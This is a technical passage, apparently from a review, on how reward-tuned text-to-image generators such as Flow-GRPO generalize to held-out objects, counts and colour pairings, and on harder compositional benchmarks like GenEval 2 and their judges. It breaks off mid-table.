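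Reversals are common with another kind of training, which compresses a generator so that it needs fewer drawing steps. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five compressed generators with their originals on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. With one image per prompt, the compressed version scored higher in all 20 comparisons, but with more images the original overtook it in 16.

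## Testing objects, counts and combinations left out of training

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium learned through reward tuning to put a cup to the left of an umbrella, but the tuning included both objects. To find out whether the skill extends to other content, developers use a held-out split, leaving some content out of tuning and testing the model on it afterwards.

### What to leave out

| Left out | Practised in training | Test prompt | What success shows |
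|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "a cow left of a bench", "a cup left of a cow" | "a cup left of a bench" | The model did not just memorize a picture for each prompt |
| Object class | cows, benches, cups | "a toaster left of a kite" | The skill works for objects the model did not practise |
| Count | two, three and four cows | "five cows" | Counting works beyond the practised numbers |
| Pairing | red cars, blue dogs | "a blue car" | The model can put a familiar colour on a familiar object |

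Removing only the exact test prompts from training is the easiest option and the weakest test. *ReasonGen-R1* (2025), which trains image generators to reason in text before producing an image, generated 12,552 prompts in GenEval's style and removed the 185 that matched test prompts. It also widened the vocabulary from 80 objects to 308, which makes training more varied, but the model can still train on every object, colour and template in the test. Flow-GRPO's headline score of 0.95 also comes from a split that leaves out only exact prompts.

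Leaving out object classes removes much more of the training data, because every prompt that mentions any of them must be dropped. If a developer leaves out 20 of GenEval's 80 objects, 14,160 of the 25,280 possible position prompts remain. Of the rest, 9,600 pair a left-out object with a kept one, and 1,520 use two left-out objects. The choice of objects also matters. COCO includes forks, knives and spoons, and a model trained on knives and spoons probably learns most of what it needs to draw forks.

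The evaluator also needs a comparison group of new prompts about practised objects, and should test both groups before and after tuning. The share of the gain that transfers is then

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain on left-out content}}{\text{gain on practised content}}.$$

Unless a test also measures the gain on objects used in training, readers can't tell whether a 20-point gain on left-out objects is nearly as large as that gain or only half as large.

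### Unseen object classes

Liu and colleagues trained a version of Flow-GRPO on 60 GenEval objects and tested it on the other 20. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *dFlowGRPO*, using their own variant of the training method on FUDOKI, a model that builds images from a fixed set of discrete symbols. Choi and colleagues also report a score on unseen categories for their faster method.

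| Skill | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO | After the method of Choi and colleagues | FUDOKI | After dFlowGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Colours | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
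| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 | not reported | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain carries over to objects left out of training. A model trained with Flow-GRPO on 60 objects gained 26 points on objects outside that set, compared with 32 points on the official benchmark after training on all 80. FUDOKI, trained with dFlowGRPO, gained 21 points on left-out objects, compared with 32 (0.61 to 0.93) after training on all 80. This suggests that about 80% of the gain transfers with Flow-GRPO and two thirds with dFlowGRPO. These figures are rough because they compare different training runs on different prompts. Neither paper reports how its 60-object model did on new prompts about those 60 objects.

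Position improved the most in all three cases, so the models did not just learn good arrangements for particular pairs of objects. The smallest gain was FUDOKI's on single objects, from 0.74 to 0.76. Twenty classes allow only 20 single-object prompts, so a few hard ones can keep that score low.

Choi and colleagues report a score of 0.93 against 0.90 for Flow-GRPO, which is weak evidence that their method generalizes better. Their figures for the base model and Flow-GRPO exactly match those of Liu and colleagues, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the models. Their table also omits attribute binding. If the overall score is the average of six skills, as usual, the missing value is about 0.81.

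### Unseen counts

For counting, Liu and colleagues trained on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested on prompts for five or six. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

Much of Flow-GRPO's improvement in counting did not transfer to prompts asking for five or six objects. On the official counting prompts, which ask for two to four, it raised the score from 0.50 to 0.95, removing 90% of the failures. On prompts for five or six, it removed 40%, and more than half of the tuned model's images still had the wrong number of objects.

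The single figure of 0.48 doesn't show how the model fails. The model might usually draw four objects, the largest number in its training, or it might miss by one in either direction. It might also do well on five and badly on six. A table of requested against drawn counts would distinguish these cases. Some failures may also be detector errors, because five or six objects of the same kind overlap more often than two or three do, and the detector struggles with crowded boxes. Having people count the objects in a sample of the images would help identify those errors.

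### New ability starts with practised objects

Zhang and Liu followed the gain during training, whereas the other tests on unseen classes compare finished models. They also used the comparison group that the other studies lack. They left 20 of the 80 classes out of every training prompt and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a single graphics card.

Their first run trained on all the skills and used about 14,000 images. Under the strict rule, the success rate rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on 256 prompts about left-out objects, and from 0.51 to 0.56 on 322 official prompts that the run had not trained on. This small early gain carried over easily to unseen objects, but it was almost entirely sharpening. On every skill, one tuned image was worth only two base images, and 97% to 98% of the gain came from prompts that the base model could already solve. Zero-coverage prompts, which the base model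 had failed in all 32 attempts, reached an average success rate of 0.02.

The second run used only position prompts for training. Zhang and Liu tested it on 59 prompts with two practised objects, 39 with one practised and one left-out object, and 49 with two left-out objects. The last three columns cover only the zero-coverage prompts in each group, which number 13, 16 and 17.

| Training images | All prompts, both practised | All prompts, one left out | All prompts, both left out | Zero-coverage, both practised | Zero-coverage, one left out | Zero-coverage, both left out |
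|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

After 26,000 images, the gain was as large on left-out objects as on practised ones. By 78,000 images, the model had gained 36 points on prompts with two practised objects and 23 points on prompts with two left-out objects, so 64% of the gain transferred. On zero-coverage prompts, which measure new ability, only 31% transferred (0.14 against 0.45). An early gain on left-out objects is a poor sign of how well a new skill will generalize, because the skill may not have appeared yet.

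Prompts with one object left out of training did no better than prompts with two, so one unfamiliar object was enough to slow the model's learning. This suggests that the model first learned to place particular objects and slowly extended the skill to others, rather than learning the meaning of "left of" all at once.

Zhang and Liu checked two other explanations for the gap. The left-out objects being harder to place can explain only a small part of it, because the released Flow-GRPO model, which trained on all 80 classes, solves the zero-coverage prompts in the three groups at rates of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.78. To test whether the prompts had fallen into unequal groups by chance, they randomly reassigned the zero-coverage prompts to the groups 100,000 times. At 78,000 images, fewer than one in 10,000 reassignments produced a gap as large as the real one.

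The run stopped at 95,000 images, while the Flow-GRPO settings listed by Choi and colleagues imply about 4.7 million, so the gap might have closed with more training. Liu and colleagues' 60-object model placed unseen objects correctly 84% of the time, which suggests that the gap does shrink. But Zhang and Liu's run made no progress on either kind of object between 78,000 and 95,000 images, and they do not know why. They trained in five segments and reset the optimizer, which sets the size of each update, at the start of every segment. These resets may have contributed.

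### Familiar colours on familiar objects

A pairing split tests whether a model can combine things it was trained on only separately. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) calls this ability feature-combination generalization, where the objects and their relations stay the same and only the combinations of their features change.

Suppose the training prompts are only for red cars and blue dogs. A model can earn full reward by using the colour in the prompt, or by making all cars red and all dogs blue. Prompting it for a blue car shows which rule it learned. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) similarly argues that, for image generators in general, many solutions can fit the training data without working beyond it.

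Developers often create a test set by setting aside random prompts, but this doesn't work for pairings. With cars, dogs and three colours, there are six prompts that give the two objects different colours:

| Prompt | Random split | Pairing split |
|---|---|---|
| a red car and a blue dog | train | train |
| a red car and a green dog | train | train |
| a blue car and a red dog | train | test |
| a blue car and a green dog | test | test |
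| a green car and a red dog | train | train |
| a green car and a blue dog | train | train |

The random split tests "a blue car and a green dog", but the model has already trained on a blue car in the third prompt and a green dog in the second. Any other test prompt would leak in the same way, because each pairing occurs in two of the six prompts. The pairing split removes both prompts with a blue car from training. The model still trains on cars in two other colours and on blue dogs, so only the combination of blue and car is new.

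GenEval's colour test has the same leak on a larger scale. None of its 94 prompts is in Flow-GRPO's training file, but each of the file's 8,824 attribute-binding prompts pairs two objects with colours. That makes 17,648 pairings, or about 22 for each of the 790 possible ones. If the prompts are random, the probability that a given pairing never appears is about $e^{-22}$, or less than one in a billion.

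Zhang and Liu found that the base model gets the prompt "a purple carrot" right in 7 of 128 images and the tuned model in 20 of 32. The training file probably contains about 22 prompts that ask for a purple carrot next to something else, so this pairing was probably not left out of training.

A proper test would remove every training prompt that contains any of a chosen set of pairings. Choosing a fifth of the pairings, 158 of 790, would remove about 36% of the attribute-binding prompts, because each prompt has two pairings and stays in only if neither is chosen ($0.8^2 = 0.64$).

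The test should also vary how many pairings the model trains on. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about computer-rendered scenes. It reserves 20% of all combinations of object properties for testing and trains separate models on 80%, 40% and 20% of the combinations. On one dataset, Super-CLEVR, new combinations were as easy as familiar ones at these levels, so the researchers cut the training share to 10%, 5% and 1%. A reward-tuned generator might pass a test of new pairings when tuned on many combinations but fail when tuned on few.

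No study seems to have tested a generator tuned on GenEval's reward on pairings left out of its training. The new adjective–noun pairs in T2I-CompBench++ are new only relative to that benchmark's own training prompts, so a model tuned on GenEval prompts could have been trained on some of them.

Research on generators without reward tuning suggests that there is room to improve. *SEDGE* (2026) proposes a method for drawing unusual combinations and compares it with several strong generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. Given "a peacock eating ice cream", some of them drew a peacock touching the ice cream instead of eating it. Others added stray wings or birds to pictures of suitcases. *Learning by Analogy* shows a baseline model omitting the sunglasses when asked for a cat with sunglasses. These examples don't provide success rates, but they illustrate failures that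 a pairing split could measure.

### The same detector and familiar objects

The tests on left-out objects and counts all use GenEval's detector, which favours the tuned model's tendency to draw separate objects on plain backgrounds. If that style carries over to left-out objects, it could explain a few points of the 26-point gain, though probably not most of it. Human raters could check this by judging images of the left-out objects from the base and tuned models.

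"Unseen" here also means unseen during reward tuning. The left-out classes are everyday COCO objects that the base model learned to draw from its original training images, and it already scored 0.96 on the 20 single objects in Liu and colleagues' test. The results therefore show that skills can spread to other things the model can already draw, but provide little evidence about objects it draws badly or has never seen.

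Scores may also differ by chance between training runs. Like Zhang and Liu, Wan and colleagues trained each model only once, because repeated runs would have cost too much. They did generate the official GenEval images with three random seeds. The base model scored between 0.60 and 0.63, while the tuned model stayed at 0.93. Choi and colleagues trained two versions of their method three times each, and the standard deviation of the official score was 0.01 or less. This suggests that the large gains are not due to chance, but they report no such spread for unseen categories, where their method and Flow-GRPO differ by only 3 points.

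A stronger test would use objects outside COCO and have people judge the images. Bhatnagar's 140 prompts about such objects come closest.

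## Checking the gain on other compositional benchmarks

Evaluators can also test the base and tuned models on another compositional benchmark, which changes both the prompts and the scorer, and compare the gains skill by skill. If the model learned only GenEval's wording or its detector's weaknesses, most of the gain should disappear. If it learned to place or count objects, its scores for those skills should rise on the other benchmark too.

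### Flow-GRPO on T2I-CompBench++

Liu and colleagues used T2I-CompBench++ to check the model that scores 0.95 on GenEval. T2I-CompBench++ has its own prompts, with different objects and relations, and it scores positions and counts with a different object detector. The ratio in the table below is the gain on T2I-CompBench++ divided by the gain on the closest GenEval skill. For colour, that skill is attribute binding, because both kinds of prompt give two objects a colour each.

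| T2I-CompBench++ skill | Base | Tuned | Gain | Closest GenEval skill | Gain there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 | Position | +0.75 | 0.35 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.083 | Counting | +0.45 | 0.18 |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 | none | | |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 | none | | |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 | Attribute binding | +0.34 | 0.11 |
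| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 | none | | |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 | none | | |

The 2D position result is strong evidence of a real skill. The base model scored about the same as FLUX.1-dev (0.286), a generator almost five times its size. Tuning nearly doubled the base model's score, on prompts and a detector that were not used in training. Position accounts for about half of the total gain across the seven skills.

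Scores rose by an average of 0.13 on the three skills rewarded in training and 0.03 on the other four. Among the rewarded skills, those with a larger share of the training prompts gained more, though position also had the most room to improve.

Some unrewarded skills improved about as much as rewarded ones, though. Shape rose slightly more than colour, although GenEval has no shape prompts, and 3D position rose almost as much as counting. This may be because the tuned model leaves out objects less often, as Zhang and Liu found on GenEval's position prompts, and a prompt about two objects can't score well if one is missing. But that should have helped with texture too, and texture fell slightly.

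The flat score for other relations is weak evidence either way, because CLIP, which scores this category, gives very different generators nearly the same number. Janus-Pro-7B scores far below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on colour (0.51 against 0.80) but almost the same on other relations (0.314 against 0.315). A real improvement might therefore barely change the score.

### The same test on other tuned models

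*Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CGPO, a variant of Flow-GRPO that trains more often on prompts whose images earn mixed rewards. CGPO scored 0.96 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 for a Flow-GRPO model trained for the same paper.

Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*) replaced the detector with DeFlowCritic, a network that scores half-finished images. They trained it on 5,007 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, each paired with one correct prompt and several deliberately wrong ones. They compared the tuned generator with one tuned by a fast version of Flow-GRPO, which trains on GenEval's reward without guidance or a KL penalty.

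The five models tuned on GenEval-style prompts, including Liu and colleagues' original, have similar T2I-CompBench++ results. Compared with the base model, 2D position rose by 0.22 to 0.26, counting by 0.07 to 0.10, shape by 0.05 to 0.08 and 3D position by 0.04 to 0.08. Texture changed by between −0.01 and +0.02. The small gain on shape is therefore probably real, but the small loss on texture probably isn't.

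The agreement is too loose to rank the methods. On 2D position, CGPO scored 0.514 and Li and colleagues' reproduction of Flow-GRPO scored 0.504, but the original Flow-GRPO model scored 0.545. The gap between the two Flow-GRPO training runs was about four times the gap between CGPO and the reproduction.

### Gains on whole benchmarks

The same ratio can compare whole benchmarks. The table adds three outside tests. GenEval 2 is Kamath and colleagues' harder successor to GenEval, DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and UniGenBench++ covers ten dimensions from style to grammar. The table also includes two models that did not train on GenEval's reward.

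*IRIS* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tuned Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The method uses no scorer and rewards the model for being less certain about each next piece. Training used GenEval's 553 test prompts, so a GenEval score would not be a fair test.

In *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with their method G²RPO, using CLIP and HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences, as rewards.

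All scores below are out of 100. The T2I-CompBench++ scores are unweighted averages across the seven skills, or across the five that Chen and colleagues list.

| Tuned model | Training signal | Gain on GenEval | Outside test | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval rules | 32 | T2I-CompBench++ | 52.4 | 59.4 | 0.22 |
| CGPO | GenEval rules | 33 | T2I-CompBench++ | 52.4 | 59.6 | 0.22 |
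| DeFlowCritic | critic network | 28 | T2I-CompBench++ | 52.4 | 59.4 | 0.25 |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval rules | 32 | GenEval 2 | 18.1 | 23.4 | 0.17 |
| DeFlowCritic | critic network | 28 | GenEval 2 | 18.1 | 21.4 | 0.12 |
| Flow-GRPO, Li and colleagues' copy | GenEval rules | 31 | DPG-Bench | 83.5 | 85.4 | 0.06 |
| CGPO | GenEval rules | 33 | DPG-Bench | 83.5 | 85.5 | 0.06 |
| IRIS, 1 billion parameters | model's own uncertainty | none | T2I-CompBench, five skills | 31.8 | 51.4 | none |
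| IRIS, 7 billion parameters | model's own uncertainty | none | T2I-CompBench, five skills | 42.9 | 50.1 | none |
| G²RPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | none | UniGenBench++ | 61.6 | 69.2 | none |

Every score on the other benchmarks rose, but the models tuned on GenEval prompts gained between a twentieth and a quarter as much on them as on GenEval. The GenEval gain of about 30 points is therefore a poor guide to how much such a model will improve on other benchmarks.

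The base model can also match the GenEval 2 result. Khan and colleagues had it start eight images per prompt and kept the one their critic rated highest partway through generation. This method scored 24.1, compared with 23.4 for the Flow-GRPO model with a single image.

### Gains without a compositional reward

IRIS and G²RPO make all these results harder to interpret, because they raised compositional scores without a scorer that checked composition directly. With IRIS, the smaller Janus-Pro went from 0.49 to 0.79 on colour and from 0.13 to 0.26 on 2D position. The larger one improved much less, from 0.65 to 0.78 on colour and from 0.19 to 0.25 on 2D position. Some of this improvement is a weak model catching up, since even 0.26 on 2D position is below the 0.285 that untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores.

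The smaller model also improved on benchmarks that test skills beyond composition. Its score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 on WISE, which tests world knowledge, and from 0.50 to 0.57 on the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, which tests instruction-following. The larger model gained only 0.01 on each, about the size of the variation between random seeds.

Chen and colleagues highlight a 13% improvement on T2I-CompBench for the smaller model, based on a column labelled "overall" that rises from 0.334 to 0.378. That column can't be an average over skills, because the tuned model's five listed scores would average 0.43 even with a sixth score of zero. The column probably holds the score on the benchmark's complex prompts alone, so the individual skill scores are a better basis for judging the gain.

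G²RPO raised UniGenBench++ scores most on compound prompts, from 47 to 70. Scores also rose for attributes (67 to 80) and relations (67 to 78), but fell for style (85 to 76) and grammar (61 to 59). When Zhou and colleagues tuned the model on HPS-v2.1 alone, its HPS score reached 0.385, compared with 0.376 with both rewards, but its CLIP score fell to 0.355, below the base model's 0.388.

A gain on an outside compositional benchmark doesn't prove that the compositional reward caused it. Some of Flow-GRPO's smaller gains, such as 0.04 on colour and 0.05 on shape, could come from general changes that almost any reward tuning produces. Its gain on 2D position is harder to explain that way. Chen and colleagues also trained the larger Janus-Pro on four outside scorers, including a detector that checks where objects are. That version gained 0.13 on 2D position, compared with 0.05 for IRIS. On colour,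 the gains were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.13 respectively.

### Why a low ratio may not mean poor transfer

The base model already scores 83.5 on DPG-Bench, so a tuned model could gain at most 16.5 points, and the ratio could not exceed about 0.5. Flow-GRPO improved most on relations in GenEval, but the Flow-GRPO copy rose only from 92.8 to 93.1 on DPG-Bench's relation questions, where the base model had few mistakes left to correct. The largest gain, from 78.0 to 86.4, was in a category labelled "other".

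A hard test can shrink the gain too. Suppose tuning raises the chance of getting each element of a prompt right from 0.80 to 0.90, the elements are independent, and the whole prompt counts only if all of them are right. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Elements in the prompt | Base | Tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 11 |

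The model improved by the same amount in every row. The ratio of the last row to the second is 0.42, and a reader might wrongly conclude from it that more than half of the skill failed to transfer.

The ratio also depends on the source of the base score. Khan and colleagues report 0.91 for DeFlowCritic on GenEval, with a base score of 0.55 instead of the usual 0.63. Using 0.55 lowers the ratio for GenEval 2 from 0.12 to 0.09. On T2I-CompBench++, their scores for the base and Flow-GRPO models exactly match those of Liu and colleagues, as do Li and colleagues' base scores. Khan's and Li's groups probably copied these scores, so the gains they report for their own models may partly reflect differences in settings.

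Such differences can be large. Liu and colleagues report a colour score of 0.51 for the untuned Janus-Pro-7B, and Chen and colleagues report 0.65. The gap of 0.14 is larger than the 0.13 the model then gained from tuning in Chen and colleagues' work, and may exist because they had it write a description of the picture before drawing.

### Which benchmarks a paper reports

A ratio can be computed only for benchmarks that researchers chose to run and publish. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment* shows how much this choice can matter. One of its comparison models, trained on GenEval's reward plus an aesthetic score, scored higher than the base model on T2I-CompBench++ (55.2 vs. 52.4) but lower on GenEval 2 (12.5 vs. 18.1). A paper that included only the T2I-CompBench++ result would have reported successful transfer.

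Many papers instead test transfer by measuring how the images look. *OP-GRPO* (2026), another method for tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tests generalization with unseen metrics for image quality and human preference. Wan and colleagues report that their GenEval-tuned model improved on five quality and preference scores for DrawBench prompts and fell slightly on a sixth. These results help detect damage to the images, but they can't show whether a model that learned "left of" on GenEval can apply it to other prompts.

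A compositional benchmark can also miss damage to the images. Khan and colleagues' fast version of Flow-GRPO kept nearly all of the slower version's compositional gains, scoring 22.7 on GenEval 2 and 58.6 on T2I-CompBench++. But on GenEval 2 prompts, it scored only 4.45 on HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences, compared with 6.66 for the base model and 7.13 for the slower version.

### Comparisons that are still missing

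The most direct test would score the base model and the released Flow-GRPO model on GenEval 2 with the same settings and seeds, and report position, counting and attribute binding separately. This could show whether position transfers best there too. Khan and colleagues come closest, but they give one overall score without error bars and don't say whether they used the released model or trained their own.

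Comparing models tuned on different rewards would show how much of the transfer comes from GenEval's reward. Liu and colleagues also used the same method to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. If that model's gains on shape, colour and 3D position in T2I-CompBench++ matched those of the GenEval-tuned model, the compositional reward would account for little of them. If it gained much less on 2D position and counting, most of the GenEval-tuned model's gains on those two could be attributed to the compositional reward. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

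## Harder benchmarks built after GenEval filled up

GenEval scores have little room left to rise. With rewritten prompts, the four strongest generators in the 2025 human audit got 95% to 97% of its prompts right. A replacement has to be hard for generators but easy to judge, and these demands conflict. A street scene with exactly forty people is hard to draw, but also hard for a detector or a VQA judge to check. When both the generator and the judge fail, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from the generator's mistakes or the judge's.

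One solution is to write longer prompts made of simple parts. "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" is very hard to draw, but a judge can check each part separately.

### GenEval 2

The flamingo prompt comes from GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues designed on this principle. They measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of elements, counting each object, attribute, count or relation as one. "Two metal toys" has three elements and the flamingo prompt has ten. The benchmark has 800 templated prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten elements.

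The vocabulary is also wider than GenEval's. Half of the 40 objects come from outside COCO, including flamingos and croissants. The 18 attributes cover materials and patterns as well as colours, and the counts run from two to seven. Relations include "in front of" and "behind", along with three verbs used only between animals ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over").

Kamath and colleagues had people judge the same eight generators as in their GenEval audit on half of the prompts. Annotators marked each element of a prompt separately, and a prompt counted as correct only if every element was. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 84.4% and 32.3% in the same setting. Rewriting the prompts nearly doubled FLUX.1-dev's whole-prompt score, from 15.3% to 29.5%.

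The four strongest models drew the right objects about 95% of the time. Their averages were lower for attributes (80%), verbs (65%), counts (63%) and positions (55%). Many attribute errors came from putting a colour or material on the wrong object.

### Why 85% of elements means 36% of prompts

With independent errors, a generator that gets 85% of elements right solves a six-element prompt with probability

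$$0.85^6 = 0.38.$$

Averaging over all eight prompt lengths also gives 38%, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%. By the same formula, a generator would need to get 99.1% of elements right to solve 95% of six-element prompts.

The estimate is less accurate for long prompts. This table gives the share of prompts that people judged correct when the prompts were not rewritten. Each figure comes from 50 images. The last column gives the share predicted for Gemini from its element score of 84.4%.

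| Elements | Qwen-Image (%) | Gemini (%) | Gemini, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| 4 | 46 | 58 | 51 |
| 5 | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 10 | 18 | 31 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 9 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Gemini matches the prediction up to six elements and then falls below it. The extra counts and positions in longer prompts explain little of the gap. Multiplying Gemini's success rates for the ten elements of the flamingo prompt gives 22%, but Gemini solved only two of the 50 ten-element prompts (4%). The elements seem to interfere with each other, so a generator that can count flamingos and place croissants in separate pictures may fail to do both in one.

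### How well the judge does

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Soft-TIFA, the judge used in GenEval 2, by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The geometric-mean version reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The judge's main weakness was verbs, where it scored the four strongest models at 31.4% and people scored them at 65.0%.

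AUROC measures only whether the judge ranks images correctly, and the scores themselves are too high. Without rewriting, Soft-TIFA gives Gemini 44.6% on whole prompts, while people give it 31.0%. Soft-TIFA therefore scores the model 13.6 points above people, whereas GenEval scored it 17.7 points below them. For example, if the judge gives 0.10 to the one wrong element in a ten-element image and 0.99 to each of the other nine, the geometric mean is 0.79, while people give the image zero. GenEval 2 is therefore better for comparing two models than for estimating how often either one succeeds.

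### Other successors

Several other benchmarks combine more requirements in each prompt. *Echo-4o* (2025) introduces GenEval++, which tests combinations such as colour with position, or counts of several objects. GPT-4o scores 0.74 overall and FLUX.1-dev scores 0.31. The published scores imply that each model was scored on only 40 images per skill, or 280 in total, so GPT-4o's lead of 0.06 over the second-best model is only about 1.6 standard errors. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) is much larger, with 5,000 prompts at three levels of difficulty.

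*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. Half of all the prompts test text rendering. One judge works through a checklist, and a second, trained on reviews by human experts, grades the image as a whole, because an image can pass every item on a checklist and still make no sense.

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of ability, which can make an overall score misleading. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) averages five scores: alignment with the prompt, text rendering, reasoning, style and diversity. In the results listed by *Nucleus-Image* (2026), Qwen-Image has the highest average, 0.539. Its alignment score is already 0.882, and the average is low mainly because of diversity (0.197) and reasoning (0.306). *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports ten main criteria on 600 prompts, in English and Chinese and in short and long versions.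 Separate criteria can show which abilities get worse with tuning, such as style, which dropped after Zhou and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev. A simpler version of their method did worse on layout too.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test requirements that earlier ones mostly left out. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests negation with 4,800 prompts such as "a non-red cup". The cup must still appear, so a model can't pass by leaving it out. Across eleven generator set-ups, accuracy on a single colour fell from 85.0% when the prompt asked for it to 31.3% when the prompt ruled it out. In 41.5% of failed statements, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

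Elfatairy and colleagues' judge uses detectors, as GenEval's does, but newer ones. On 600 images, it agreed with the majority of three annotators at a kappa of 0.72. A single annotator agreed with the other two at 0.66, though that comparison is noisier. The researchers also used 140 of those images to choose the judge's settings, which may have raised its score slightly. Still, the result suggests that GenEval's problem was its ageing detector, not the use of detectors in general.

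For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 of the hardest prompts they could devise with the help of AI. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass needle that points to the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator tested, met every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes code to draw the picture, reached 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive.

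Prompts like these are also hard to judge automatically. To help the judge, Hu and colleagues have a program draw boxes or lines on the image, and a vision-language model checks that they are in the right place. On 117 questions that needed this, the judge's agreement with people rose from 68.4% to 91.5%. The full procedure averages 59.5 model calls per image.

GenOlympiad is too hard to judge most reward-tuned models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 1.0 out of 100 and gets zero in five of the nine categories, so even a large gain in counting to four might not show up. Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote its prompts.

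DynEval, from Marjit and colleagues, is a judge that writes its own questions for any prompt instead of using a fixed test. It was trained on 250,000 examples graded by a larger model. Marjit and colleagues also compared the judges of several benchmarks on images that people had rated. On the six collections where every judge has a score, the average rank correlation with people's ratings (1 would be identical order) is 0.64 for DynEval, 0.59 for GenEval 2's judge, 0.53 for plain VQAScore, 0.50 for UniGenBench++'s judge and 0.47 for TIIF-Bench's. These numbers come from DynEval's developers, who describe UniGenBench++'s judge as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although that benchmark used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

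| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Agreement with people | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | 800 | Qwen3-VL-8B, one question per element | AUROC 94.5% | 35.8% of prompts, judged by people (Qwen-Image) |
| GenEval++ | 280 | automatic | – | 0.74 (GPT-4o) |
| TIIF-Bench | 5,000 | GPT-4o | rank correlation 0.47 | – |
| OneIG-Bench | 2,440 | questions written by a language model | developers report closely matching rankings | 0.539 (Qwen-Image) |
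| UniGenBench++ | 600 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, or an offline model | rank correlation 0.50 | 69.2 among FLUX.1-dev variants |
| WeGenBench | 4,000 | checklist, plus a judge trained on expert reviews | developers report strong correlation | – |
| NegT2IBench | 4,800 | detectors | kappa 0.72 | 31.4% (BLIP3-o NEXT) |
| GenOlympiad | 801 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with drawn evidence | 95.3% of 365 questions | 23.9% (Nano Banana Pro) |
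| DynEval | any | its own 4-billion-parameter model | rank correlation 0.64 | – |

### Training on GenEval 2's judge

GenEval 2 appeared in December 2025, and by September 2026 *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) was using its judge as a training reward. Yu and Lu wanted a reward with room to improve, because PickScore barely varied on images from four strong generators. PickScore also agreed with GenEval 2 on which of two images for the same prompt was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, little better than chance.

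CAST scores every element separately and uses the judge's attention to estimate which part of the image each score depends on. If an image gets the monkeys right but the cows wrong, training reinforces the monkeys' region and discourages the cows' region. Flow-GRPO would give the whole image a single reward.

Yu and Lu created 1,024 training prompts structured like GenEval 2's, none of which matches a test prompt. Training and testing use the same scoring procedure and the same frozen Qwen3-VL-8B model. Yu and Lu tuned two strong open-weight generators with only 2,048 images per run.

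| Generator | Version | GenEval 2 overall | Counting | Position | Qwen-Image-Bench (overall quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
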